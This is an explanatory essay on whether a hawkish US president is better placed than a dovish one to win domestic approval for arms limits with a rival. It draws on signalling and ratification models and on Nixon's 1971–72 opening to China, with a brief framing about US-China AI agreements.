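# Whether only a hawkish US administration could sell arms limits with a rival

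## The claim and what would count as evidence for it

The American political saying "Only Nixon could go to China" means that a leader with a reputation for toughness can make agreements with an enemy that a conciliatory leader could not get accepted at home. Richard Nixon, a Republican, had made his name hunting communists in the 1940s and 1950s. In February 1972, as president, he flew to Beijing to meet Mao Zedong, the head of a communist government that the United States did not recognise. Commentators have since used the phrase for Ronald Reagan's dealings with the Soviet Union, Menachem Begin's peace with Egypt and many smaller reversals.

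The idea slightly predates Nixon's visit to China. Nixon announced the trip on television in July 1971. That December Mike Mansfield, the Senate Democratic leader, told an interviewer that it took a Republican, and "perhaps only a Nixon", to break with past policy and survive it, a view he had already heard from others. *No, Not Only Nixon Could Go to China*, a Wilson Center essay by the historian Pete Millwood, calls the idea a myth and traces it to that interview. The columnist Walter Lippmann, quoted in The Australian, thought Americans had raised no outcry because the man reversing the policy was a certified anti-communist. Both men were guessing, because no Democratic president had gone to Beijing and suffered for it, so they had nothing to compare Nixon's reception with.

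The question has come back because the United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence, and since 2024 Joe Biden and then Donald Trump have reached understandings about it with Xi Jinping. Anyone who wants agreed limits on building or using advanced AI has to decide whether to press the current administration or wait for one with a different reputation.

### Hawks, doves and parties

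A hawk is a leader known for favouring pressure and military strength over compromise with rivals, while a dove is known for favouring negotiation and compromise. Goldfien, in *To Agree or Not to Agree* (2025), sorts leaders by whether they prefer confrontation or cooperation as a strategy. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, in *The Ratification Premium* (2018), a study of how presidents get arms treaties through the Senate, define hawks as more willing than doves to give up consumption at home for a stronger position against foreign adversaries. On either account hawkishness is a matter of degree. A president's reputation matters more to the claim than private conviction, since voters and senators can only react to what they believe about the president.

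Party is a rough guide to hawkishness, and much of the research treats Republicans as hawks and Democrats as doves. Kreps and colleagues show from Senate votes that Democrats have supported arms control more than Republicans have. But some Democrats are hawks, and party affects votes for reasons unconnected with hawkishness. A Republican senator who opposes a Democratic president's treaty may think it dangerous, or may simply want to deny the president a victory. In Kreps and colleagues' model, a partisan senator votes exactly as a somewhat more hawkish senator with no partisan motive would, so researchers cannot tell the two apart from votes alone.

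The saying is hard to test because Republican presidents could get their treaties approved more easily for either of two reasons. Senators may trust a hawk's judgement, or Democratic senators may vote for arms control whoever signs it while Republican senators go along with a president of their own party. If the second explanation is right, a dovish Republican would do just as well as Nixon, and a hawkish Democrat would gain nothing from being hawkish.

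The label of hawk or dove also has to come from a president's record before the talks began. Reagan entered office with a reputation as a hard-liner and left it a strong proponent of arms control. If we label him by his final years, the best-known example of a hawk making peace becomes an example of a dove making peace. Kreps and colleagues point out that the idea still has a limit, because if leaders regularly act against type (do the opposite of what their reputations predict), the reputations stop meaning anything.

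### Opening relations and limiting arms

Nixon achieved a rapprochement in Beijing, meaning the start of working relations between former rivals. Goldfien allows that a rapprochement may amount to no more than a cold peace. An arms limit is an agreement by which rivals cap, cut or ban a weapon or a military activity, and Nixon and Mao did not sign one. In 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a whole class of missiles. The Senate approved it the following year by 93 votes to 5.

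Visiting a rival and agreeing to limit arms make different demands on a president at home. A visit needs no vote, so opponents can complain about it but cannot stop it. An arms limit requires the country to give up weapons it has or could have, relying on a rival's promise to do the same, and it normally needs the votes of people who are reluctant to approve it. Nixon's trip to Beijing, which gave the saying its name, is therefore fairly weak evidence about arms limits, even if everything Mansfield said about it was right. Nixon's arms agreements with the Soviet Union, signed in Moscow three months later, are better evidence.

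### How the United States approves an arms limit

In American law, a treaty is an agreement that the president ratifies after two-thirds of the Senate consents, which means 67 votes if all 100 senators vote. A president's party almost never holds 67 seats, so the pivotal senator, the one whose vote decides whether the treaty reaches two-thirds, tends to be someone the president has to win over. New START, the nuclear treaty that Barack Obama signed with Russia, passed by 71 to 26 in 2010. It needed 65 of the 97 votes cast, so it would have failed if seven of its supporters had voted no.

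*International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan, 2023), a guide for members of Congress, cites an estimate that more than 90 per cent of American agreements with other countries are executive agreements, which bind the country without the two-thirds Senate vote that treaties require. Some rest on ordinary legislation, which needs a simple majority in each house. Others rest on an earlier treaty, or on the president's own constitutional powers, which require no vote. Presidents also make commitments that carry political weight but are not legally binding.

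The choice is narrower for arms. A provision of the U.S. Code dating from 1961 bars any action under an Act of Congress from obliging the United States to limit its forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner" without a treaty or further legislation. The Senate went further when it approved treaties on conventional forces in Europe and on chemical weapons in the 1990s, declaring that it would consider such limits only as treaties.

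The main exception dates from 1972, when Nixon came back from Moscow with two agreements: a treaty restricting defences against ballistic missiles (the ABM Treaty) and an Interim Agreement capping the launchers for offensive ones. The Department of State (1972) recommended sending the ABM Treaty to the Senate and the Interim Agreement to both houses for a joint resolution, reasoning that the latter was narrow, temporary and meant to hold only until the two sides had negotiated a fuller treaty. Congress agreed, and Nixon (1972) called the Interim Agreement an executive agreement in *Remarks on Signing a Joint Resolution Approving the Interim Agreement*. The resolution needed only a simple majority in each house, but it passed the Senate 88 to 2 and the House 329 to 7, so the Interim Agreement would also have won the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty needs.

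A president can still avoid a vote by making a non-binding pledge, because the statute applies to actions that would *obligate* the United States and such a pledge creates no legal obligation. A president who doubts that Congress would approve an agreement can settle for this weaker promise. Kreps and colleagues expect Democratic presidents to be more tempted to do so as the parties move apart. If they are right, a list of treaties will leave out some of the agreements that doves made, namely those they thought they could not sell.

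### Three claims in one saying

People who repeat the saying may be making any of three claims, and evidence that would settle one may be irrelevant to the others.

The weak claim is that hawks have an advantage in selling agreements, losing less support at home than doves do for the same conciliatory act. The usual explanation is that people take a hawk's signature as a sign that the deal is safe, but suspect that a dove would sign even a bad one. A proper test would compare the same agreement, with the same rival in the same year, under two different presidents, which is impossible. The closest substitute is a matched pair, and Kreps and colleagues compare Nixon's strategic arms agreements with Jimmy Carter's, and George W. Bush's with Obama's. Survey experiments can hold the agreement fixed and change only the leader, but they ask ordinary respondents about a hypothetical case, whereas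 senators make the real decision. The weak claim would be false if doves lost no more support than hawks and made no more concessions to get their agreements through.

The strong claim is that *only* hawks can sell an agreement. One clear counterexample would refute it, and the Senate has approved at least two candidates: John F. Kennedy's Limited Test Ban Treaty, by 80 votes to 19 in 1963, and Barack Obama's New START. New START is the harder one to dismiss, because Obama had publicly called for a world without nuclear weapons, while a defender of the strong claim could reasonably reply that Kennedy was no dove. Taken literally, then, the strong claim fails. A narrower version might still be true. Doves may be unable to win approval for some limits, perhaps deep ones or ones proposed when relations are bad, whatever concessions they make. Carter's SALT II treaty, which never came to a vote,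 is the obvious case to examine. Kreps and colleagues accept the weak claim and reject the strong one. They write that if Hubert Humphrey had beaten Nixon in 1968, "he could have gone to China, but his ticket would have been more ..."

The practical claim is that those who want an agreement should wait for a hawk. This does not follow from the weak claim, because selling an agreement is only one of the things that have to happen. Goldfien separates being able to deliver peace at home from being willing to make it abroad, and argues that the qualities that help with one hinder the other. Hawks have the credibility to sell an agreement but often do not want one, while wanting one makes doves less credible.

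Some invented numbers show how much a president's willingness to seek a limit matters. Suppose a hawkish president has a 30 per cent chance of seeking a given limit and, having negotiated one, a 90 per cent chance of getting it approved, while the figures for a dove are 80 per cent and 50 per cent. If the rival is equally willing to deal with either, the hawk yields an approved limit 27 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.9) and the dove 40 per cent (0.8 × 0.5), even though the hawk is far better at winning approval. If the hawk's chance of seeking a limit rises to 60 per cent, the hawk yields one 54 per cent of the time and becomes the better prospect. Waiting for a hawk also carries a risk, since the rivals may build the weapon in the meantime. Support for the practical claim would have to come from hawkish presidents who sought limits often enough to make use of their advantage. A run of hawks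 who never tried would count heavily against it, however popular their agreements might have been.

### Three tests for each case

Simple counts of treaties are weak evidence on any of this. Republican presidents have signed more of the major arms agreements with Moscow and won larger majorities for them, yet Kreps and colleagues find no significant difference between the parties in how often their agreements won ratification. Part of the problem is a selection effect, a distortion that arises because leaders attempt agreements only when they expect to succeed. A dove who expects defeat may never sign, or may ask for less, so the treaties that do get signed make doves look better at selling arms limits than they are. Asking the same three questions about every president recovers some of the information missing from the counts.

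Proposals, envoys and instructions to negotiators are the evidence of whether a president sought an agreement. The question has to cover presidents who reached no agreement, including those who never wanted one, because a list of signed agreements alone would leave out the hawks who kept opposing arms limits.

The evidence should show whether the agreement was accepted at home and what the president conceded to get it accepted. A president's signature does not establish acceptance. Nixon signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in 1974, but the Senate did not vote on it until 1990, when it passed 98 to 0. The margin is not enough either, because a president may have won votes with a side payment, a concession on another matter given in return for support. For arms limits, that has usually meant more military spending in areas the treaty does not cover, so the overall restraint can be smaller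 than the announced cut. These concessions are hard to compare across presidents, because a larger defence budget during ratification may be a real concession from a dove but something a hawk wanted anyway. The evidence should therefore include what a president planned to spend before the bargaining began.

Evidence for the claim should cover whether the rival reciprocated and whether the agreement lasted, but there is little about the rival in research on ratification. Kreps and colleagues deliberately treat the foreign state as a fixed quantity that accepts any deal above some minimum. Goldfien argues that foreign leaders prefer to negotiate with hawks from democracies, because hawks can deliver their own public. He cites Mao as telling Nixon that he preferred rightists because the right can do what the left only talks about. In the White House's *Memorandum of Conversation between Chairman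 Mao Zedong and President Richard Nixon* (1972), Mao does say "I like rightists" and that he is comparatively happy when they come to power, but Nixon then supplies the reason. The exchange is therefore decent evidence that Mao was content to deal with a conservative, but poor evidence that he had worked out why a conservative would be the safer partner.

Whether a treaty lasts needs to be checked separately, because approval by a wide margin does not guarantee that it will. Richard Nixon, a hawk, signed the ABM Treaty, and the Senate approved it by 88 to 2. Thirty years later another Republican president, George W. Bush, withdrew the United States from it.

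## Why a hawk's signature may persuade more than a dove's

Most voters can't tell whether a rival will keep an arms limit. A president has intelligence reports and expert advisers, so voters learn something about the rival when a president agrees to a limit. How much they learn depends on what they already thought of the president, so a hawk's signature can reassure them more than a dove's.

### Advice from a biased source

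In *The Value of Biased Information* (1985), an article about how politicians use advisers, the political scientist Randall Calvert explained why a decision maker can benefit from consulting someone with a known bias. The adviser usually recommends what everyone expected, and nothing changes. But when the adviser occasionally recommends the opposite, the decision maker has a strong reason to think again. If a defence secretary who has backed every new missile for twenty years advises cancelling one, the advice carries more weight than it would from a critic of missiles. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied the argument to foreign policy and added that a neutral adviser cannot provide this kind of warning.

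In *When Does It Take a Nixon to Go to China?* (1998), the economists Alex Cukierman and Mariano Tommasi treat the leader as the adviser and the voters as the decision maker. They wanted to explain why populist parties had carried out free-market reforms and hawks had taken steps towards peace. The working paper behind the article (Cukierman and Tommasi, 1995) contains a simplified model that is easy to follow when applied to a dispute with an enemy.

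The leader knows whether conditions favour concessions, firmness or neither, but the voters, who must accept or refuse the leader's proposal, do not. A hawk proposes concessions only when conditions favour them, while a dove, who likes concessions, also proposes them when conditions favour neither. Suppose conditions favour concessions 20 per cent of the time and firmness another 20 per cent. Voters who hear a dove propose concessions can rule out only that conditions favour firmness, so they put the chance that conditions favour concessions at 0.2/0.8, or 25 per cent, and refuse. If a hawk makes the same proposal, they can be certain that conditions favour concessions, and they accept.

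The result holds only under three conditions. The case for concessions must sometimes be strong enough to overcome the hawk's dislike of them. The dove must like concessions enough to propose them even when the situation doesn't call for them. And situations that do call for them must be rare, arising less than a third of the time in this model, because otherwise voters would accept concessions from anybody. The argument also works in reverse, so a dove is the more believable advocate of a military build-up. For Cukierman and Tommasi, credibility therefore depends on the combination of leader and policy.

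In Cukierman and Tommasi's other model, the leader faces an election. Moderate policies then tend to come from the party one would expect, and only extreme ones come more often from the other side. If that carries over to arms limits, doves should sign most of the modest agreements and hawks most of the sweeping ones. As evidence, Cukierman and Tommasi cite a comparison of 13 market reforms, of which right-wing governments carried out only three, two of them military dictatorships. The comparison is suggestive, but it leaves out governments that tried and failed, and they acknowledge that Margaret Thatcher's reforms in Britain are an obvious exception.

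Cowen and Sutter (1998), in *Why Only Nixon Could Go to China*, distinguish disputes about information, which would end if everyone knew the facts, from disputes about values, which no fact would settle. Whether inspectors would catch a cheating rival is a question of information, while whether a democracy should ever deal with a communist government is, for many people, a question of values. Politicians know which kind of dispute they face, but voters do not. A right-wing president who adopts a left-wing policy therefore gives voters reason to think that the facts made it necessary, provided that they judge the president on the issue afterwards. The argument does not extend to voters who know that they object on principle, because no president's signature will change their minds.

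Tyler Cowen later summarised the paper in a Marginal Revolution blog post, *Candidate selection in an “only Nixon can go to China” world* (2013), and acknowledged that the effect does not always occur. Mao, for example, did not free the Chinese economy, though Cowen adds that Deng Xiaoping, who did, had once been a hardliner.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose the public thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a rival will comply with a proposed arms limit, and the president knows more about the rival than the public does. A hawkish president would sign with probability 0.6 if the rival is going to comply and 0.05 if it is not. A dovish president would sign with probability 0.95 if the rival is going to comply and 0.6 if it is not. (All these numbers are invented.)

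In 1,000 hypothetical situations of this kind, the rival will comply in 500. The hawk signs in 300 of those and in 25 of the 500 where the rival will not comply. So 300 of the hawk's 325 agreements are sound, and a public that sees the hawk sign should put the chance of compliance at about 92 per cent. The dove signs 475 sound agreements and 300 unsound ones, so the chance for the dove's is about 61 per cent (475 out of 775). If the public demands 70 per cent before it will accept an agreement, it accepts the hawk's and refuses the dove's, even if the text is the same.

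The hawk's advantage depends on how people saw the rival beforehand. With these signing habits, the hawk can satisfy the public if people initially saw at least a 16 per cent chance that the rival would comply, while the dove needs about 60 per cent. Above that level either president can sell the agreement, and below 16 per cent neither can, so the hawk's reputation matters only when the public is suspicious of the rival but has not given up on it.

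The calculation changes if there is an endorser, an informed figure whom the public trusts and who approves only sound agreements. The endorser blocks the dove's 300 unsound agreements and the hawk's 25, and the public accepts the rest. The probability of getting a sound agreement is then 0.475 under the dove and 0.30 under the hawk. The dove negotiates more sound agreements even without an endorser, but the public can't tell which ones they are. The calculation assumes that the endorser is always right and wants nothing in return, and the second assumption is especially doubtful in the Senate.

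### Looking moderate

An agreement may also help a hawk by making the president look more moderate, regardless of whether the rival can be trusted. Voters judge what kind of person a president is by what the president does, and many dislike extremes. Suppose a typical voter is at 5 on a scale from 0 (most dovish) to 10 (most hawkish), and voters see one president as an 8 and another as a 2. If signing an agreement makes each look one point more dovish, the first moves to 7, closer to the voter, and the second moves to 1, further away.

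This mechanism would work even if voters knew everything about the rival. It also affects the president's popularity more than the agreement's, so a hawk could become more popular by negotiating while people still doubted the treaty. And it gives doves a reason to refuse reasonable agreements to look tough. *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (Mattes and Weeks 2019) found in survey experiments that hawks have an advantage at home. *International Negotiations in the Shadow of Elections* (Melnick and Smith 2022) cites those experiments as support for both the credibility and the moderation explanations.

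### The rival and the next election

So far we have treated the rival's intentions as fixed, and known to the president but not to the public. In practice each side is trying to find out what the other wants. Schultz (2005), in *The Politics of Risking Peace*, models two states that distrust each other and have two rounds in which to learn whether they can cooperate, which separates starting cooperation from sustaining it. Doves have more reason to start, since they value cooperation more and will try it on weaker evidence. Sustaining it is harder for them, because a failed gesture confirms what their critics always said. Melnick and Smith count Schultz among the scholars who think hawks, particularly moderate ones, are the most likely to bring about lasting cooperation. However, Mattes and Weeks (2022) argue in *Reacting to the Olive Branch* that the rival's public can respond less favorably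 to a hawk's conciliatory gestures, which could offset the hawk's advantage at home.

Hawks may also get better terms. In Melnick and Smith's model, a foreign power offers to cooperate in return for policy concessions, an election follows, and the winner can try to renegotiate. In their numerical example, the foreign power can ask for a concession of one-third or two-thirds on a scale from 0 to 1. The dove would take either deal over no deal, but the hawk would take only the one-third deal. A hawk who inherits the two-thirds deal can therefore credibly threaten to walk out and get the concession reduced to nothing, which a dove can't do because everyone knows a dove would rather keep the deal.

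Voters who look ahead can give a hawk a reason to refuse a deal. If there is no agreement by election day, they expect the hawk to sign the one-third deal afterwards and the dove to sign the two-thirds deal, which is a good reason to vote for the hawk. Once the hawk has signed the one-third deal, it will stay in place whoever wins, and that reason disappears. A hawk who cares enough about re-election will therefore turn down an agreement that would benefit both countries. The hawk might even accept the two-thirds deal before the election in order to campaign on renegotiating it, and so sign worse terms than a dove would. Melnick and Smith think this less plausible in practice. If voters instead judge leaders on what they have already delivered, the hawk has no reason to refuse the one-third deal.

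Leaving an agreement does not always bring better terms. Donald Trump left Barack Obama's nuclear agreement with Iran in May 2018, promising a more comprehensive one. Melnick and Smith observe that afterward there was no room left to bargain.

### What a dove has to pay in the Senate

Voters may not follow arms control closely enough for any of this to decide whether a treaty is approved. Kreps and colleagues cite a Pew survey from December 2010, just before the Senate voted on New START, in which most Americans supported the treaty but 83 per cent had heard little or nothing about it. They therefore leave voters out of their model of the ratification premium, which is the extra side payments a dove must make, compared with a hawk, to win approval. The model has a president, a pivotal senator and an endorser, who is a legislator specialising in defence.

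Each of them wants two things, consumption at home and a strong position abroad, and values an outcome at

(1 − m_D) + γ · m_D / (m_D + m_F)

where m_D is the share of its resources that the home country spends on its military and m_F is the rival's share. The first part is what remains for consumption. The second is the home country's share of total military effort, which stands for its share of whatever the two states are competing over, multiplied by γ (gamma), the weight the politician puts on that competition. The higher a politician's γ, the more hawkish the politician.

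Kreps and colleagues derive each politician's preferred military spending from this as √(γ · m_F) − m_F. If the rival spends 10 per cent of its resources on its military and the home country spends 20 per cent, a politician with a γ of 0.9 is content with the home country's spending, and one with a γ of 1.6 would prefer 30 per cent. One with a γ of 0.625 would prefer 15 per cent, even if the rival cut nothing. A dovish enough president therefore has a reason to sign a treaty that the rival is going to break, since the treaty provides cover for cuts the president already wanted. The pivotal senator knows this, and the resulting doubt about a dove's treaties is the credibility gap.

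The game runs as follows:

1. Chance decides whether the rival will carry out its side of a treaty or cheat. The president and the endorser find out which, while the pivotal senator knows only the odds.
2. The president offers to cut the home country's forces by some amount, in return for a fixed cut by the rival. The rival agrees if the offer reaches its minimum.
3. The endorser supports the treaty or declines to.
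4. The pivotal senator, having seen what the endorser did, votes. A president whose treaty fails pays a political cost, and legislators from the other party gain something by defeating it.

What happens when the rival is in fact reliable depends on which of five types the president is.

| President | Attitude to cuts | Outcome without side payments |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | Will not cut even the minimum the rival requires | No treaty |
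| Moderate hawk | Accepts the rival's minimum but would rather cut less | Signs at the minimum, and the Senate approves |
| Moderate | Wants more than the minimum but no more than the pivotal senator will accept | Signs at the preferred level, and the Senate approves |
| Moderate dove | Wants more than the senator will accept, but would not cut even that far if the rival were going to cheat | Signs at the senator's limit, and the Senate approves |
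| Dove | Would cut as far as the senator's limit even if the rival were going to cheat | Depends on the endorser |

The saying that only Nixon could go to China holds up poorly here, even without side payments. The full hawk signs nothing. The moderate hawk's signature is credible, but the treaty is the shallowest the rival will accept. The moderate dove gets the deepest treaty the Senate would ever approve, without anyone's endorsement, because the pivotal senator can infer that this president would not have gone so far with an unreliable rival. Only the full dove has trouble convincing the Senate that the rival is reliable.

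An endorser no more hawkish than the pivotal senator can show that senator whether a dovish president's treaty is safe, by supporting it when it is and not otherwise. But defence specialists tend to be more hawkish than their colleagues, and a hawkish endorser will not support cuts as deep as the pivotal senator would accept. The president can propose the smaller cuts that the endorser likes and be sure of approval, or try for deeper cuts without an endorsement. Without an endorsement, the senator has to reject the treaty some of the time even when it is sound, because a dove who was always sure of approval would have an incentive to propose deep cuts even when the rival was going to cheat.

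The president can solve this problem by winning the endorser's support for the deeper cuts with a side payment. Kreps and colleagues show that other senators can still learn from an endorsement they know the president has bought, because they also see the price. A hawkish endorser loses more from cutting US forces if the rival keeps its own, and so demands more to support an unsafe treaty than a safe one. If the endorser would want, say, $10 billion in extra military spending to support a safe treaty and $40 billion to support an unsafe one, a senator who sees the endorser settle for $10 billion can conclude that the treaty is safe. A president with an unsafe treaty could offer the $40 billion, but the size of the payment would reveal that the treaty was unsafe.

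A president can also win over the endorser with a smaller concession than the pivotal senator would require. The senator does not know whether the rival is reliable, so a president with a sound treaty would have to offer more than a president with an unsound one would be willing to give. The endorser already knows, and needs only enough to prefer the treaty to no treaty. The concession usually has to concern defence, since an endorser who accepted funding for a bridge or a judgeship would find it awkward to argue that the country was safe.

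Kreps and colleagues show in the appendix to their article that the resulting treaty makes the cuts that a politician halfway between the president and the endorser in hawkishness would choose. More dovish presidents get deeper cuts but have to give the endorser more in return. Some will decide that this is too much and risk a vote without the endorsement, or settle for less.

The argument depends largely on two assumptions. The first is that senators can see what the endorser received, which is reasonable for a published budget commitment but much less so for a private promise. The second is that the rival does not mind the extra spending. A rival that expected it might refuse to sign, though Kreps and colleagues note that Moscow does not seem to have objected to the increases Carter and Obama offered.

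### How polarization raises the price

When the parties move apart, a Democratic president and the pivotal senator disagree more about how far to cut, and the opposition gains more from defeating the president. According to Kreps and colleagues, more presidents then want deeper cuts than the Senate will accept, and more of them have a credibility gap. They must make larger concessions to win approval, and the cuts they can get approved are smaller. The Senate can come to see a president as a dove rather than a moderate dove, even if the president's views have not changed, because the pivotal senator has become more hawkish or more partisan.

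The endorser's gain from defeating the president adds directly to the price of an endorsement. Suppose the endorser in the example comes to value that defeat at another $15 billion. The price of supporting a safe treaty rises from $10 billion to $25 billion, and the price of supporting an unsafe one from $40 billion to $55 billion. The gap is still $30 billion, so other senators can learn as much from the endorsement as before. Polarization of this kind makes arms limits more expensive, but endorsements remain informative at least until the price exceeds what the president is willing to pay.

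Democrats can also enjoy defeating a president, but they support arms control more than Republicans do, so a Republican president starts with more room to win approval for arms limits.

### How a reputation wears out

A hawk who keeps signing agreements can lose the reputation that made the first signature persuasive. In the calculation with 1,000 situations, the public thought the hawk would sign an unsound agreement 5 per cent of the time. If it comes to put that figure above about 26 per cent, its confidence in a signed agreement drops below the 70 per cent it demands, and it refuses the hawk's agreements too. Frequent signing need not do this damage if the rival visibly keeps its word each time. But compliance can take years to establish, and until then the public may struggle to tell whether the hawk has had a run of good opportunities or has mellowed. A hawk's first agreement with a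 rival should therefore be the easiest to sell on reputation alone, and later ones will depend more on how the first turned out.

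## Nixon's opening to China, 1971–1972

If a hawk's reputation matters most for the first agreement with a rival, it should have mattered in Nixon's opening to China. Nixon had spent his career attacking communism, and the United States had shunned China's government for two decades. Americans welcomed the trip. But many of them, and much of Congress, had wanted better relations with China before Nixon announced it, so it is hard to tell how much of the welcome was due to his reputation.

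### The road to Beijing

When Mao's communists won the Chinese civil war in 1949, Chiang Kai-shek's government retreated to Taiwan, and the United States continued to treat it as the government of all China. Washington refused to recognise Mao's government, opposed its entry to the United Nations, and banned trade and travel. Nixon supported these policies. But Crean (2017) points out in *With Fear and Favor*, a history of how the policy changed, that Nixon had concentrated on communist subversion at home and kept his distance from Chiang. He was a hawk on communism but had said fairly little about China, so he had few statements to take back.

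In October 1967 Nixon wrote in the journal Foreign Affairs that a billion talented people could not be left "to live in angry isolation". In the same article he warned against rushing to recognise Beijing, admit it to the United Nations or offer it trade. In 1968 a campaign aide sent the article to the China lobby, Chiang's American supporters, believing it showed Nixon was on their side.

Nixon ordered a review of China policy in February 1969, but told Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, to keep talk of rapprochement out of the newspapers. In March, according to Millwood's Wilson Center essay, Nixon vetoed a State Department proposal to lift restrictions on private travel. Small relaxations followed, along with private messages through Pakistan and Romania. In April 1971 the Chinese invited an American table tennis team to visit. That July, according to the Richard Nixon Foundation,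 Kissinger feigned a stomach ache in Islamabad and went secretly to Beijing. Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, invited Nixon to China at his first meeting with Kissinger, and Nixon announced the invitation on television on 15 July.

Nixon's visit lasted from 21 to 28 February 1972 and produced the Shanghai Communiqué. In it the United States acknowledged that Chinese on both sides of the Taiwan Strait held that there was one China and that Taiwan was part of it. The United States also said that its ultimate aim was to withdraw its forces from Taiwan. Mike Mansfield had gone further in March 1968, proposing that the United States itself adopt the position that Taiwan was part of one China, with reunification only by peaceful means. Montana re-elected him to the Senate two years later with more than 60 per cent of the vote.

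### The reaction at home

*What Nixon's 1972 China Trip Says About US-China Relations Today* (Kafura, 2022) collects polls from before and after the trip, and Gallup has published its own polls from the time.

| Date | Pollster | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May 1971 | Harris | 70% wanted friendlier relations with China |
| July 1971, after the announcement | Opinion Research Corporation | 66% thought the planned visit a good thing |
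| August 1971 | Harris | 59% favoured recognising the communist government |
| March 1972, after the visit | Gallup | 68% thought the trip would be very or fairly effective for world peace |
| August 1972 | Harris | 70% rated the trip positively |

Public support was about as high before Nixon's announcement as after it, though the poll questions differed, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Kafura concludes that the public already supported an opening to China when Nixon pursued one. Nixon's Gallup approval rating rose modestly, from 49 per cent in January 1972 to 53 per cent just before the trip and 56 per cent afterwards.

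One poll fits badly with the idea that people are reassured when a hawk signs an agreement. Crean reports that in October 1971, 68 per cent of Americans approved of the coming visit, but 52 per cent worried that Nixon might "get fooled and trapped" by his hosts. Many people must have supported the trip without being sure that Nixon would bargain successfully. The other explanation, that a hawk gains by looking moderate, has slightly better support. Nixon's approval among people under 30 rose from 46 per cent in June 1971 to 57 per cent after the announcement, though the pollster warned that the sample was small.

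Conservatives objected, but few did much about it. Late in July 1971 William F. Buckley, the editor of National Review, and ten other prominent conservatives announced that they were "suspending" their support for Nixon. They had several complaints, but Buckley told Kissinger that China was the catalyst. Buckley later travelled to Beijing with the press and wrote that Nixon had "toasted the bloodiest, most merciless chief of state in the world". John Ashbrook, a congressman from Ohio, ran against Nixon in the Republican primaries in protest at his dealings with China and the Soviet Union. In New Hampshire, eight days after Nixon left China, Ashbrook won 9.7 per cent of the vote to Nixon's 67.6. Pete McCloskey, who opposed the Vietnam War and ran to Nixon's left, won twice Ashbrook's share. In November Nixon carried 49 of the 50 states.

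The conservative revolt may have been mild more because Nixon was a Republican than because conservatives trusted his judgement. Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, warned a conservative youth group in September against opposing the trip. A month later the United Nations voted to seat Beijing and expel Taiwan's government, and a furious Reagan told Nixon to announce an American boycott of the UN. Nixon ignored this, and Reagan did not break with him. One conservative academic supported the trip partly because he feared that Nixon would turn to liberals for support if conservatives deserted him.

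Nixon also had little to fear from the Democrats, who had been asking for an opening. Senator Edward Kennedy, a likely opponent in 1972, had called for normal relations in March 1969 and could hardly complain when Nixon pursued them. Kennedy said nothing after the announcement, so a White House aide pointed out his silence to newspaper columnists until he issued a statement of support. Any Republican president, hawkish or not, would have had this advantage, while a Democrat who went to Beijing would have had to contend with Republican opposition.

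### Who said it first

Mansfield's remark appeared in U.S. News & World Report on 6 December 1971. He was definite that it took a Republican but said only "perhaps" about Nixon. The magazine's heading, "Only a 'Nixon' Could Go to China", dropped the "perhaps" and did not mention Republicans.

The idea, which Mansfield had picked up from others, may have originated in the White House. In *Richard Nixon and Henry A. Kissinger on 15 April 1971*, Hughes, Garrity and colleagues transcribe a telephone call made while the table tennis players were still the main news from China. Kissinger had just briefed a Newsweek reporter, and Nixon hoped he had mentioned "the fact no Democrat could have done it", adding that "the hawks trust me". Kissinger replied that he had made the point. So Nixon was promoting the idea three months before there was a trip to explain. The day before the call, according to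 the USC U.S.-China Institute, he had worried that the China initiative "doesn't help us with folks".

Crean found an earlier version of this claim from someone with no stake in Nixon's success. In October 1970, James Thomson, who had argued for a new China policy inside the Kennedy and Johnson administrations, published an article saying that only Nixon had the necessary credentials, which were "Republicanism, conservatism, and anti-communism". Thomson sent it to Kissinger with a note suggesting that China "could make heroes of you both". His article is better evidence than Mansfield's remark because he wrote it before anyone knew how the public would react. But he listed the three credentials together, so the article doesn't help separate the effect of Nixon's party from that of his hawkishness.

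### What had changed in the 1960s

In the 1950s, it was dangerous for an American politician to question the isolation of China. But in 1963 Roger Hilsman, a State Department official, said in a speech that communist rule in China was there to stay, and he drew no significant condemnation. The next year J. William Fulbright, the Democratic chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, proposed a public discussion of better relations and received 12,000 letters, most of them favourable. In 1966 Fulbright held televised hearings at which the political scientist Doak Barnett recommended "containment without isolation", a phrase the press took up.

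By 1968 the Democratic platform called for changes to the rules on trade and travel, and the party's candidate, Hubert Humphrey, was speaking of "peaceful bridges" to mainland China. Some liberal Republicans wanted their own party to take the lead. The China lobby, which had once held both parties to its position, lost the lease on its New York offices in 1969. Coyer (2013) argues in *Congress, China and the Cold War* that the rapprochement would have been impossible without these shifts, particularly those in Congress.

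Politicians were slower to believe that public opinion had changed. At a conference in January 1969, the Republican senator John Sherman Cooper thought public opposition still made a new policy extremely difficult. Don Edwards, a Democratic congressman, cited polls in which most people favoured easing the restrictions on trade and travel, but expected most members of Congress to lose support among their constituents if they asked for more than that. Richard Solomon, who worked for Kissinger, later called the opening "an enormous political risk" for Nixon. The polls of 1971 suggest the risk was smaller than it looked. Nixon still deserves some credit for taking it, since he did not have those polls in 1969.

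Fear of a backlash had also held back the Democratic presidents before Nixon. Turner (2008), in *Containment and Engagement*, finds that officials under Kennedy and Johnson came to favour engaging China but remained wary because Republicans had blamed Democrats for "losing" the country to communism in 1949. Even so, Turner thinks China's hostility was the greater obstacle. In the late 1960s Mao was waging the Cultural Revolution, a violent campaign against supposed enemies within China, and Beijing ignored Johnson's signals. Johnson's failure to open relations is therefore poor evidence that a Democrat couldn't have done so in 1971.

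### Whether Humphrey could have gone

Humphrey would probably have wanted to go to China. He had talked of building bridges and had taken on Barnett as an adviser. But not every Democrat would have encouraged him. Dean Rusk, Johnson's secretary of state, thought Nixon's trip was too hasty, and the veteran diplomat Averell Harriman worried that it would alienate the Soviet Union.

Beijing was willing to receive a Democrat. In April 1971 Zhou invited Mansfield, about ten days before sending Nixon's government an invitation. Nixon then had Mansfield's visit postponed until after his own. Millwood asks why Humphrey could not have gone if Mansfield could. Mansfield's invitation is only limited evidence that Humphrey could have, because a senator could visit without committing the United States to anything, while a president would have had to answer for what happened to Taiwan.

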